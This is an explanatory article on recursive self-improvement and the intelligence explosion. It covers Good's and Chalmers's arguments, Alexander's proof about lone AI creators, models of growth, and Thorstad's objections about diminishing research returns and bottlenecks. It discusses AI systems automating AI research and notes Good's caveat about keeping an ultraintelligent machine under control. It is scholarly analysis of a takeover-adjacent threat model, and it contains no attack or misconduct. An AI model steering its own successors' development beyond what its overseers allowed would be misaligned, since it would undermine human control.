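# Recursive self-improvement and runaway progress: does each AI design have to beat the one before it?

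## What is meant by an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn, and machine intelligence rises far beyond the human level in a short time. People have discussed the idea since the early years of computing, for much of that time outside universities. It is now a practical matter because the companies that build the most capable AI systems use them to help build the next ones. In the usual description, every system is better than the one that built it. This leaves open whether every system has to be better, and whether progress would run away, since the systems could improve at every step and still level off.

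### Good's argument and its history

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than any human and could design even better machines. Good had no doubt that an explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

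Good's argument relies heavily on his definition of ultraintelligence, which requires superiority in every intellectual activity and therefore in machine design. A machine that beat every human at chess, law and medicine but was mediocre at designing AI would not be ultraintelligent in this sense, and his argument would not apply to it.

He was also more guarded about what would follow the first ultraintelligent machine than the famous passage suggests. He called that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess what principles its successors would work on. His argument therefore doesn't require later machines to resemble earlier ones.

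The thought was older than the 1965 article. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, finds the same mechanism in a paper that Good wrote in 1959, and quotes Turing in 1951 on machines that would soon outstrip human powers. Later writers each added something:

- Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, calculated how quickly computing might improve once artificial computer scientists joined the human ones.
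- Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that minds greater than human would create still greater ones on ever shorter time scales.
- Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, listed recursive self-enhancement beside extra hardware and fast transistors as reasons why AI might pass the human level quickly.
- Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, recast Good's passage as a philosophical argument with explicit premises.
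- Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) took up the idea of a "seed AI", which Bostrom called a variation on Turing's "child machine" in a line that the encyclopedia article *Recursive self-improvement* quotes.

### Successors, lineages and the loop

A *successor* is an AI system that an earlier system designed or helped to build, including a modified version of itself. A *lineage* is a chain of systems, each made by or from the one before. *Design capacity* is how good a system a person or AI can design, as distinct from how well they do other tasks. *Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which an AI system's improvements also raise the ability to make further improvements.

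That last condition excludes much ordinary progress. Engineers may release a better translation program every year, but the programs don't get better at making translation programs. Improvement is recursive if an AI system finds a more efficient way to train AI systems, and the resulting system finds the next efficiency gain sooner.

Recursive self-improvement need not amount to an intelligence explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the gains escalate or quickly fizzle out. Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define it as a chain of events that leads, fairly rapidly, from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers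 at OpenAI and Anthropic, define it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as AI speeding up AI progress so much that advances which would have taken years take months or less.

A sharp acceleration that died out after a year would satisfy Chan and colleagues' definition, even if the resulting systems were nowhere near as far ahead of humanity as Muehlhauser and Salamon have in mind. The older, stricter definition, a rapid rise to far beyond human intelligence through recursive self-improvement, is closer to Good's. A common standard for "far beyond" is superintelligence, which Bostrom's earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills.

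The phrase "self-improvement" suggests one program editing its own code, and some writers have meant that. *Seed AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human intervention, perhaps starting from very little intelligence. Neither Good's argument nor the loop that AI companies are trying to build requires a single program that rewrites itself.

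In a laboratory, the loop might begin with AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks using software tools) proposing changes to how the laboratory trains its models. The agents write the code and test the changes on small models. Automated tests score the results, and people choose which changes go into the next large training run. The resulting model takes over the agents' work, and the process repeats. Improvements feed back into the research as long as the new model does it better than the old one did, even though no program has rewritten itself and humans may have made every important decision.

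Ord lists several other routes. An AI system might:

- design better chips, or better tools for making them;
- make pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, cheaper or more effective;
- adjust its own weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned;
- rewrite its harness, the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools.

These differ greatly in how long it takes to get from a system to its working successor, which Ord calls the *generation time*. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use better software for research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

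Feedback of this general kind is not new. Engineers have long designed better computer chips with programs that run on existing chips, and no explosion followed. Chan and colleagues suggest that the difference may be how much of the work AI does. As AI systems take over more of the research from humans, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the work that produces the next one.

### Intelligence, speed and numbers

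A lineage of AI systems can grow in the intelligence of each system, the speed at which it runs, or the number of copies at work. Writers often don't distinguish between these kinds of growth, and "intelligence explosion" is now used for all three.

Chalmers stipulates that a system that runs twice as fast, with nothing else changed, is no more intelligent than before. In a *speed explosion*, faster processors make for faster designers of processors, so the design cycle keeps getting shorter. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could in principle each happen without the other. To illustrate why speed may not be enough, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He called a human-level mind that merely thinks fast "weakly" superhuman, and thought that "strong" superhumanity would be profoundly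 different.

In a footnote, Chalmers also mentions a *population explosion* of artificial researchers, an idea he attributes to Solomonoff. Solomonoff observed that training the first very intelligent machine costs a great deal, but the next one costs little because the contents of one machine's memory can be copied into another. He guessed that ten thousand copies of the first human-level machine might exist about ten years after the original, roughly matching his count of the computer science community. Chan and colleagues write that if AI systems reached expert level in AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

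It is less clear how much those copies would achieve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes gains in capability, which widen the range of research tasks that AI can do, from gains in efficiency, which let the same computers supply more AI labour and so act like population growth. Simple models often assume that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, which the paper calls implausible for AI research. Solomonoff raised a similar worry forty years earlier, writing in an afterword that two experts in one head are better than two in one room. Human colleagues can convey only a limited amount through speech, he argued, while the parts of a single large machine could share everything.

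Suppose that a laboratory's AI agents find a way to run themselves at half the cost. The same budget now pays for twice as many agents, the larger group may find the next saving sooner, and research speeds up even though no agent is smarter than its predecessor. Ord notes that several recent economic models of self-improving AI describe this case. Because they measure efficiency, he thinks they model a "labour explosion" rather than an explosion of intelligence itself. In a labour explosion, each system has to be cheaper or faster than the one before it, but it doesn't have to be smarter. Ord still regards these models as something of a lower bound, since AI systems that can make themselves cheaper could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

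### The shapes of growth

Suppose a single number measures how capable a system is, and the first system in a lineage scores 2. The table shows the next four systems' scores under three different rules.

| Shape of growth | Rule for each successor | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Exponential | double | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
| Faster than exponential | multiply the score by itself | 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 |

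Linear growth adds the same amount each time. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each time, like money at compound interest. When growth is faster than exponential, the factor itself keeps rising. The three rows agree on their first two entries, so an observer who had seen only two systems could not tell which row the lineage was on. (Ord makes a stronger point about real measurements: returns over any limited stretch cannot settle whether a process will explode.)

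In every row, each system beats the one before it, but this is also true of sequences that grow much more slowly. For example, a lineage that starts at 100 and gains 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, with the gain halving each time, keeps improving forever but never reaches 120. Requiring every successor to be better is therefore a much weaker condition than requiring runaway progress.

*Singular growth* would exceed every finite level before a finite date if the model describing it held throughout. This can't happen if generations arrive at fixed intervals, however steeply their scores rise, because each generation's score is finite. The generations have to get shorter. Suppose that computers double in speed in two years, the faster machines bring about the next doubling in one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. Infinitely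 many doublings would then fit into four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to go to infinity like this. People who use such models think the models may fit for a while, perhaps over a very large range of capability, before they stop fitting.

AI progress could also be alarming without taking one of the steeper shapes. If AI made research ten times as fast and never sped it up again, each year would bring what used to be a decade of progress, even though the curve would keep its old shape.

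Good tied the start of the explosion to a level of intelligence, whereas *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) ties it to the state of the whole research process. In its model, improvement begins to amplify itself when the process crosses a stability boundary, whatever the AI's level of intelligence. The model accounts for the delay before a gain feeds back into research and for how research opportunities change as capability rises, so two laboratories with equally intelligent systems could be on opposite sides of the boundary.

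### Two meanings of "must"

The statement that each successor must beat its predecessor can be read as a prediction that better designers are bound to produce better designs, so that once a machine surpasses its makers at designing machines, the rest of the series follows. Good's passage follows this reasoning. The prediction would fail if a system outdid its makers at most tasks but was no better than they were at designing machines. It would also fail if a system could design something better but never did, because it was unwilling or somebody prevented it. Chalmers allows for this second kind of failure, since he expects a sequence of ever more intelligent machines if each machine does what it is capable of.

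The same words can state a requirement that each system improve on its maker, or the chain stops. This is nearly true for a lone program that overwrites itself and keeps no copy, since a bad rewrite damages the only thing that could have repaired it. But when a laboratory's training run produces a worse model, the laboratory still has the old model, the researchers and the tests, and can try another design. It loses the time and computing power that went into the failed run. Even a real decline in capability need not be final. Ord notes that in mathematical models somewhat richer than the standard ones, capability can dip for a while and still explode later.

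Unlimited progress neither requires nor follows from each AI design beating the one before it. Even if better designers often produced worse designs, a laboratory that discarded the failures could still see its systems improve without limit. Or every designer might produce a better one, but by a margin that shrinks each time, so that no system ever scores above some fixed level, such as 120.

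## The argument that each generation can build a better one

Good argued in two sentences that a machine better than humans at designing machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers split the reasoning into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to decide which premise is false. His version depends mostly on one assumption about how the ability to design machines grows with intelligence.

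### The three premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. *AI* is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument climbs through these levels:

1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
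2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers loosely defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but that he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

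Every premise is qualified by "absent defeaters". A *defeater* is anything that stops a system, human or artificial, from using its capacity to create intelligent systems, such as disaster, unwillingness or prevention. Chalmers kept this definition narrow because the conclusion would be close to trivial if anything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater. A lack of design ability is therefore not a defeater, and if AI+ turned out to be unable to design anything better than itself, the argument would be wrong. Chalmers admits that the line is blurry in places. When a project runs short of resources, one could say either that it can't use its capacity or that it never had it.

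He gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to do it faster. He later made the evolutionary argument secondary, partly because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that intelligence might evolve only by extraordinary luck. Even then, any beings able to ask how intelligence evolved would be among the few for whom it had.

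The extension premise relies on people building AI by a method they can easily improve. Humans could do all of the work up to this point. Only the amplification premise requires machines to design machines.

### The induction

Suppose that AI+ exists. Chalmers calls the first such system AI₁, and its creator, which may be human or artificial, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ (the Greek letter delta), and one system counts as "significantly" more intelligent than another if the difference is at least δ. AI₂ is then a system that AI₁ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AI₁. AI₃ stands in the same relation to AI₂, and so on. The argument for amplification runs:

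1. If AI+ exists, then AI₁ exists.
2. For every n above zero, if AIₙ exists, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.

The first line is true by definition. The third assumes that enough steps of size δ add up to superintelligence, which someone could doubt. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If every system is 10% more intelligent than its creator, the lineage reaches that multiple in 49 steps. If every system is twice as intelligent as its creator, it takes seven.

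The second line is the controversial one. Chalmers derives it from a claim that he labels (c): if a system is significantly more intelligent than its creator, it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any that its creator can create. For AI₁, the reasoning goes like this:

- AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ.
- By claim (c), AI₁ can create a system that is at least δ more intelligent than anything AI₀ can create.
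- AI₀ created AI₁, so AI₁ is one of the things that AI₀ can create.
- AI₁ can therefore create a system at least δ more intelligent than itself. Absent defeaters it will, and the result is AI₂.

AI₂ is now significantly more intelligent than its own creator, so the same reasoning produces AI₃, and it can go on forever.

Claim (c) assumes that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this a *proportionality thesis* and describes it as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

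The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of improvements, each exponentially smaller than the one before, reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because every step has to be at least δ. His reply shows that the argument is valid, but not that real systems would keep taking steps of that size. If the gains in a lineage shrank this way, the next system would eventually improve on the last by less than δ. It wouldn't qualify as AIₙ₊₁, and claim (c) would be false of that lineage. Chalmers accepts that someone could question the thesis on these grounds.

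The induction also leaves out how long each step takes. To justify "soon after", Chalmers adds the assumption that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain, so that later steps take less time than the step from humans to AI+.

### Who has to be beaten

The first step looks safe, even to someone who doubts the rest. Suppose a machine can design better systems than its makers can. Then it can design something better than the best system they can design. The machine is itself one of their designs, so it can design something better than itself. This step doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence or an estimate of how large the gains would be.

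However, Chalmers defines AI+ by comparison with the most intelligent individual, while building an advanced AI system takes a research community, using chips, software and published results that thousands of other people produced over decades. A machine could be more intelligent than anyone alive and still be a worse designer than that community. Chalmers doesn't settle whether the creator in his induction is an individual or a community. He describes it only as "human or artificial", and in a more formal version he takes AI₀ to be "us", which could mean either.

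Suppose the most intelligent human is at level 100 and, working alone, could design a system at level 80. The research community together designs one at level 110, which counts as AI+. If design capacity is exactly proportional to intelligence for individuals, the new system working alone is a 10% better designer than the best human working alone, so it can design a system at level 88, well below its own level. In this example, the proportionality thesis holds for individuals, but the sequence of better systems still ends with the first AI+.

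Solomonoff separated these cases in 1985. One of his milestones was a machine with problem-solving capacity near that of a single human in the fields people designed it for. A later milestone was a machine with capacity near that of the whole computer science community, followed by one with many times that capacity. He expected copying to raise capacity from one researcher's to a whole community's, and calculated that computing costs would then halve every two years instead of every four.

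The most obvious way to repair the argument is to copy the AI. If AI₁ means a large population of copies, it should be compared with a community of people, and it isn't obvious that the copies would work together as well as people do. Humans together can solve problems that no individual can, but *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a blog post about an essay in *Science* by James Evans and colleagues, calls it hollow to conclude that AI agents would do the same if people let them socialise. Copies of a single system might also share the same blind spots, whereas human colleagues who trained in different places often catch each other's mistakes.

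Alternatively, AI₁ could join the community that built it. Together, they should be able to design at least as well as the makers could alone. If AI₁ contributes anything the makers couldn't have done without it, the next system can be better than AI₁. But one more excellent colleague among thousands may contribute very little, perhaps enough to go from 110 to 110.5. Each system would still improve on the last, but this gives no reason to expect proportionate gains.

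AI₁ would also inherit its makers' work. It could read their code and papers, so it wouldn't have to rediscover what they already knew. What a designer can build therefore depends on its surroundings as well as its intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet objected more generally that intelligence is always part of a broader system, and that the theory of an intelligence explosion treats it as a brain in a jar. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) responds that no major technical writer in the field thinks problem-solving can go on independently of its environment. It adds that human brains work much better than those of other primates in an extremely broad set of environments, and keep working even on the Moon.

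MIRI's example shows that a better brain can be an advantage almost everywhere, but not how much a better designer adds when the computers, experiments and colleagues stay the same. How much each generation improves on the last depends on that. The argument's first step holds only if AI₁, with its copies and whatever tools and human help it has, is a better designer than the community that built it.

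### A proof about lone creators

One formal result weighs against Good's argument. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) concludes that, for one theoretical type of intelligence and under idealised assumptions, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can't create a more intelligent one without outside help.

His measure depends on naming very large *ordinals*, which extend the counting numbers beyond infinity. The first ordinal after all the finite numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, and so on. Alexander represents ordinals by computer programs that print other programs. A program that stops without printing anything has level 0. A program that prints the level-0 program has level 1, and a program that prints the level-1 program has level 2. A program that goes on forever, printing a program of each finite level in turn, has level ω. In general, a program's level is the smallest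 ordinal above the levels of everything it prints. An AGI's score is the smallest ordinal above the levels of all the programs it knows to represent ordinals.

Now suppose that an AGI called X creates another called Y. X knows Y's code, and X also knows that Y is truthful, meaning that everything Y knows is true. The proof then takes a few steps:

- X can write a program P that prints whatever Y would print if someone told Y to spend eternity listing the largest programs of this kind it could think of.
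- Because X knows that Y is truthful, X knows that everything on the list is a genuine program of this kind.
- X therefore knows that P is one too.
- P's level is the smallest ordinal above everything on Y's list, which is the same as Y's score.
- X's score has to be above the level of every such program it knows, including P, so X scores higher than Y.

Each generation therefore scores lower than the one before. A descending series of ordinals always ends after finitely many steps, so the lineage can't continue forever. The proof doesn't apply if two AGIs each write part of Y and each keeps its part secret from the other, because neither then knows all of Y's code. Alexander compares this to Darwin's principle that no organism fertilises itself for endless generations without occasionally crossing with another.

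On this measure, claim (c) is false for a lone creator, but the measure is far from what most people mean by intelligence. Alexander assumes that an AGI knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, however long the deduction would take. He allows that Y might be faster than X and better at solving problems, despite its lower score. The proof's conditions are also hard to meet in practice. A laboratory has all the code and weights of a model it has trained, but it doesn't know that everything the model accepts is true. The proof is still a useful warning, because it shows that "a better designer makes a better design" is not a truth of logic and can fail on some measures of "better".

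The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued against Chalmers that a machine limited to ordinary computation can never create one that goes beyond it, so ordinary AI can never lead to AI++, meaning AI far more intelligent than a human. Chalmers answered that AI++ doesn't need to go beyond ordinary computation. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all be within the limits of ordinary computation, and nothing suggests that Einstein was close to those limits.

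### A rising curve with a ceiling

The argument can be stated with a function D(x), the level of the best system that a designer of level x can make. The "designer" means everything that takes part in the design, including copies, tools and any human colleagues. Chalmers defines an equivalent function in the formal version of his argument, but the examples below are invented.

Every system can beat its predecessor if humans can build something better than themselves and D(x) rises whenever x rises. Suppose humans are at 100 and D(100) is 110. A system at 110 is a higher-level designer than humans are, so D(110) is greater than D(100), and therefore greater than 110. The same reasoning applies to each later system. It also holds when designers don't do their best. If humans build a system at 105 when they could have reached 110, that system can still build one above 110.

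The lineage can stall if either condition fails. If D(100) is 100 or less, the lineage never starts, which Chalmers calls failure of takeoff. Solomonoff described two early programs in roughly this position. Newell and Simon couldn't get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Lenat's Eurisko did well in several problem areas, but he hadn't managed to get it to devise good heuristics (rules of thumb for solving problems) for itself. If extra intelligence makes no difference to design capacity, D is flat, and humans might build a system at 110 that can only build another at 110. Chalmers lists this as one way the proportionality thesis might fail.

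When both conditions hold, the lineage can still run into a ceiling. Suppose that

D(x) = 110 + 0.5(x − 100).

Each extra point of intelligence in the designer adds half a point to its best design. Starting from humans at 100, this rule produces the lineage with halving gains described earlier: 110, 115, 117.5 and so on. The lineage never passes 120 because D(120) is 120, so a designer at that level could only make its equal. D itself has no upper limit. A designer at 1,000 could build a system at 560, but the lineage never produces such a designer.

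Chalmers gives a similar case in percentages, in which a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to about 21%, so a lineage starting at 100 would level off just above 121. That machine would be remarkable by human standards, but it would not be a superintelligence in Chalmers's sense.

A lineage that keeps improving grows without limit only if the sum of its percentage gains does too. The table compares four lineages that all start at 100 and have a first gain of 10%.

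| Later gains | Levels of the first four systems | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Each is half the one before | 110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9 | Never passes about 121.4 |
| Each is 99% of the one before | 110, 120.9, 132.7, 145.6 | Reaches 100 times the start in 65 generations, but never passes about 17,000 times |
| 10% divided by the generation's number (5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on) | 110, 115.5, 119.4, 122.3 | Passes every level eventually, but takes over 600 generations to double |
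| Always 10% | 110, 121, 133.1, 146.4 | Reaches 100 times the start in 49 generations, with no limit |

Every system in the table beats the one that made it. The lineage whose gains shrink by 1% each time has a ceiling, but the ceiling is so high that the lineage passes any reasonable threshold for superintelligence on the way. By contrast, the lineage whose gains are 10% divided by the generation's number has no ceiling at all, and would need about six billion generations to grow tenfold. So the existence of a ceiling tells us fairly little on its own. What matters is how quickly the gains shrink and how far the lineage gets first. (These percentages also assume a measure of intelligence that roughly matches the ordinary idea, since Chalmers concedes that the argument will fail on some rescaled measure.)

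Only the lineage with constant 10% gains satisfies the proportionality thesis. The thesis requires that if one designer is 10% more intelligent than another, its best design is at least 10% more intelligent than the other's. If D(100) is 110, then D(110) has to be at least 121. Under the rule with the ceiling at 120, D(110) is only 115, about 4.5% more than 110. Continual improvement requires only that D rises, but an explosion also requires that the gains don't shrink too fast.

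### Weaker versions of the thesis

Chalmers offered several ways to restrict the proportionality thesis, rather than claiming that it holds for all possible systems and all the way to infinity.

The claim that each generation can build a better one might hold only for one class of systems. The argument would still work if there were some property φ such that an AI with φ can always produce a significantly more intelligent AI with φ, and humans can produce an AI+ with φ. For example, φ might be a particular type of architecture, and the conclusion would follow even if no other type could keep producing better successors. This version risks making the first condition true by definition, since someone could define φ as the ability to produce a better system that also has φ. The question would then be whether people can build anything with that property.

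The thesis could also apply to a single value of δ instead of every possible increase, and to a limited number of steps. Chalmers suggests 100 steps as an example, provided that 100 increases of δ are enough to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means 100 times the human level, each step has to improve on the one before by about 4.7%.

Under these restrictions, a critic has to give a reason why the gains would shrink before the hundredth step. The laws of physics presumably limit how intelligent a machine can be, and Chalmers accepts this, but a limit beyond the hundredth step doesn't affect the restricted argument. Defenders still have to identify a class of systems for which the gains persist over the whole range, because Chalmers's restrictions don't identify one.

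Chalmers also notes that the process need not begin at the human level. A much less intelligent system could start it if it could improve itself or design better systems, and if its successors could do the same. Solomonoff expected a machine that could usefully work on improving itself to arrive some years before one that matched a human. Chalmers thinks humanity is still the clearest example of a designer able to start the process, and that less intelligent systems might not have the capacity.

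### The support for proportionality

Chalmers briefly gives two main reasons for believing the thesis. He expects a 10% increase in intelligence-related capacities to lead to all sorts of intellectual breakthroughs, which would increase the next generation's intelligence by much more than 10%. He also notes that fairly small differences in design capacity between humans seem to lead to large differences in what they design. For example, Turing could design a computer, while an average person could design nothing of comparable importance. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the paper's author, philosopher David Thorstad, complains that Chalmers supports the thesis only briefly, with observations of this kind.

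The comparison with Turing suggests that D rises, perhaps steeply, within the human range, but it doesn't show that the curve stays steep far above that range. The computers that Turing helped to design were nowhere near as intelligent as he was, so his D(x) was far below x. Nobody has a scale for checking whether the difference between Turing and an average person is small, or whether the difference between a computer and nothing is proportionate to it. Turing also worked with engineers and other mathematicians, which again raises the question of whether the designer is a person or a community.

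Chalmers argues that even if returns diminish, a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects. In his later reply, he imagined a being that could do the work of the Manhattan Project, which took hundreds of geniuses five years, in one second. It would be far beyond us, even if its intelligence were close to the limit. He may be right, but he would then be giving up the claim that each system is much more intelligent than the last.

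The same reply contains a parody of Good's argument, prompted by a teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley. If people taught a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including teaching teachers, the superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, though almost nobody expects one. Chalmers suggests that people may not be able to teach a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better teachers. He adds that the limits of the brain may lead to diminishing returns.

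The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't establish the conclusion. A defender can reply that teachers have to work with the brains their pupils have, while an AI designer can change the machine itself. This difference removes one source of diminishing returns, but AI design may have others.

In 2012, Chalmers replied to the 26 commentaries that a journal had published on his article. He counted about seven wholehearted sceptics, only three of whom had engaged with his arguments in detail, and expressed "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis. He wrote that evaluating the thesis would require careful thought about the structure of the space of possible intelligences, and he suspected that the success of his argument might depend largely on this.

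## The case that the gains run out

Chalmers wanted critics to challenge the proportionality thesis, and Thorstad (2024) did so in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the claim that machine intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond ours.

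An intelligence explosion would require very fast growth. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take 20 years. Most models of an intelligence explosion therefore assume singular growth, which is faster than exponential. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that such growth will happen, though he doesn't claim it is physically impossible. He argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has offered enough evidence to outweigh those reasons.

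### Extraordinary claims

Thorstad begins with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it was unlikely before anyone produced specific evidence for it. Growth rarely keeps accelerating through several orders of magnitude, so he thinks a few suggestive considerations can't make it likely that AI's growth will.

World population shows how a forecast that extrapolates accelerating growth can go wrong. Its growth accelerated for a while and then slowed. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous model from 1960 it became infinite by 2026. There are now a little over 8 billion people, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

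This first reason concerns the burden of proof and doesn't deny any particular premise of the argument for an explosion. The burden is lighter for weaker claims. Thorstad separates the hypothesis he attacks from weaker claims about AI and economic growth, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, an assessment of the recent criticism by philosophers, reaches a similar middle position. It rejects the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could soon change the capabilities of large AI models enough to matter for safety. Such a change could meet Chan and colleagues' definition, on which years of advances take months or less, even if no machine became a thousand times more intelligent than a human.

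Defenders can also question the low starting probability. Economic growth became much faster after farming spread, and faster again after the Industrial Revolution. If this is the right precedent, another acceleration would be less surprising. A sceptic can answer that growth settled at a higher but fairly steady rate each time, and that an economy can grow enormously without anyone becoming more intelligent.

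### Ideas that get harder to find

The next objection, which has the most data behind it, is that researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. *Research productivity*, the progress that a given amount of research produces, then falls. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The first fish are in shallow water and easy to fool, while the later ones are deeper and more cautious, so each catch takes longer.

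His largest example comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who compared the growth of various industries, products and firms with the research that went into it. He adds figures for medicine and farming:

| Field and period | What the figure measures | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Researchers needed to keep the density of components on a chip doubling at the usual rate | More than 18 times as many |
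| New drugs, 1950s–2000s | Drugs that the US regulator approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation | From over 40 to under 1 |
| Crops in developed countries, 1971–1991 | Research spending, after inflation, and the growth of yields per acre | Spending rose by over 60%, while yield growth fell by 15% |

Chip density doubled roughly every two years from 1971 to 2014, a rise of about three million times, and the industry kept up this pace by employing many more researchers. Productivity, measured as percentage growth per researcher, fell eighteen-fold, even though a researcher in 2014 was contributing to far larger absolute gains than one in 1971. As the blog Nintil explains, Bloom and colleagues ask how much research effort it takes to keep progress going, and don't try to settle whether progress has stagnated.

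The drug figure is less clear as evidence about ideas. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of drug-development methods, reports that the number of drugs per research dollar has halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of about 80-fold. But *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* attributes part of the decline to regulators, who have raised the standard of evidence and tolerate less risk, and to companies, which have added staff and complexity to their research. The number of new drugs each year stayed roughly flat while costs rose. Some of the extra money therefore paid for more thorough testing, which doesn't mean that good drugs were harder to think of.

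People in all three fields kept making better products or discovering new ones, so falling productivity is not evidence that an AI system could not build a better successor. Thorstad accepts that falling productivity may be no great obstacle to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people know. He is concerned about many cycles of improvement, because small declines compound. If each gain were 5% smaller than the last, the fiftieth would be only about 8% of the first. He denies that gains stay proportionate for that long, and he discounts Chalmers's example of Turing partly because it comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy ideas were still available.

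AI systems doing research might avoid some of this decline. Human researchers spend years learning what earlier ones discovered, and this burden grows as knowledge accumulates. In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky points out that every new human has to start from scratch, whereas software can copy knowledge. Thorstad accepts that AI systems would be good at handling large amounts of knowledge, but thinks this removes only one cause of the decline, because the easy discoveries would still be gone.

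A stronger reply is that the number of researchers could grow faster than the difficulty of the problems. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteen-fold increase in researchers means that each doubling took roughly 14% more of them than the one before. Chip companies had to hire those researchers, whereas AI systems can do AI research themselves. If each doubling of their ability added more than 14% to the effective research workforce, and AI research became harder at the same rate as chip research, the doublings would come faster and faster even as research productivity fell. Thorstad notes that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing productivity. The figures from Bloom and colleagues therefore show that a lineage needs a growing research effort to keep improving at the same rate, but they don't rule out runaway growth.

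### Bottlenecks

Extra researchers are less useful if they all have to wait for the same thing. Suppose one cycle of AI research takes ten weeks. Nine weeks go to coding and analysis, and one to waiting for a training run. If AI systems make the coding and analysis ten times faster, the cycle takes 1.9 weeks. If they make it instantaneous, the cycle still takes one week, so no improvement in coding or analysis can make the research more than ten times as fast. Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, applies the same arithmetic to the parts of an algorithm.

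Thorstad expects bottlenecks in both software and hardware. Computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time, and some of their methods may already be close to the best possible. Better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate power. AI might speed up some of these processes, but he finds it implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight, and one slow process can delay the whole loop.

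Yudkowsky answers that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them. In his example, the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. In the laboratory with the ten-week cycle, researchers with unlimited free coding could put more effort into planning each training run, or look for experiments that needed less computing power. The one week of waiting might then shrink too.

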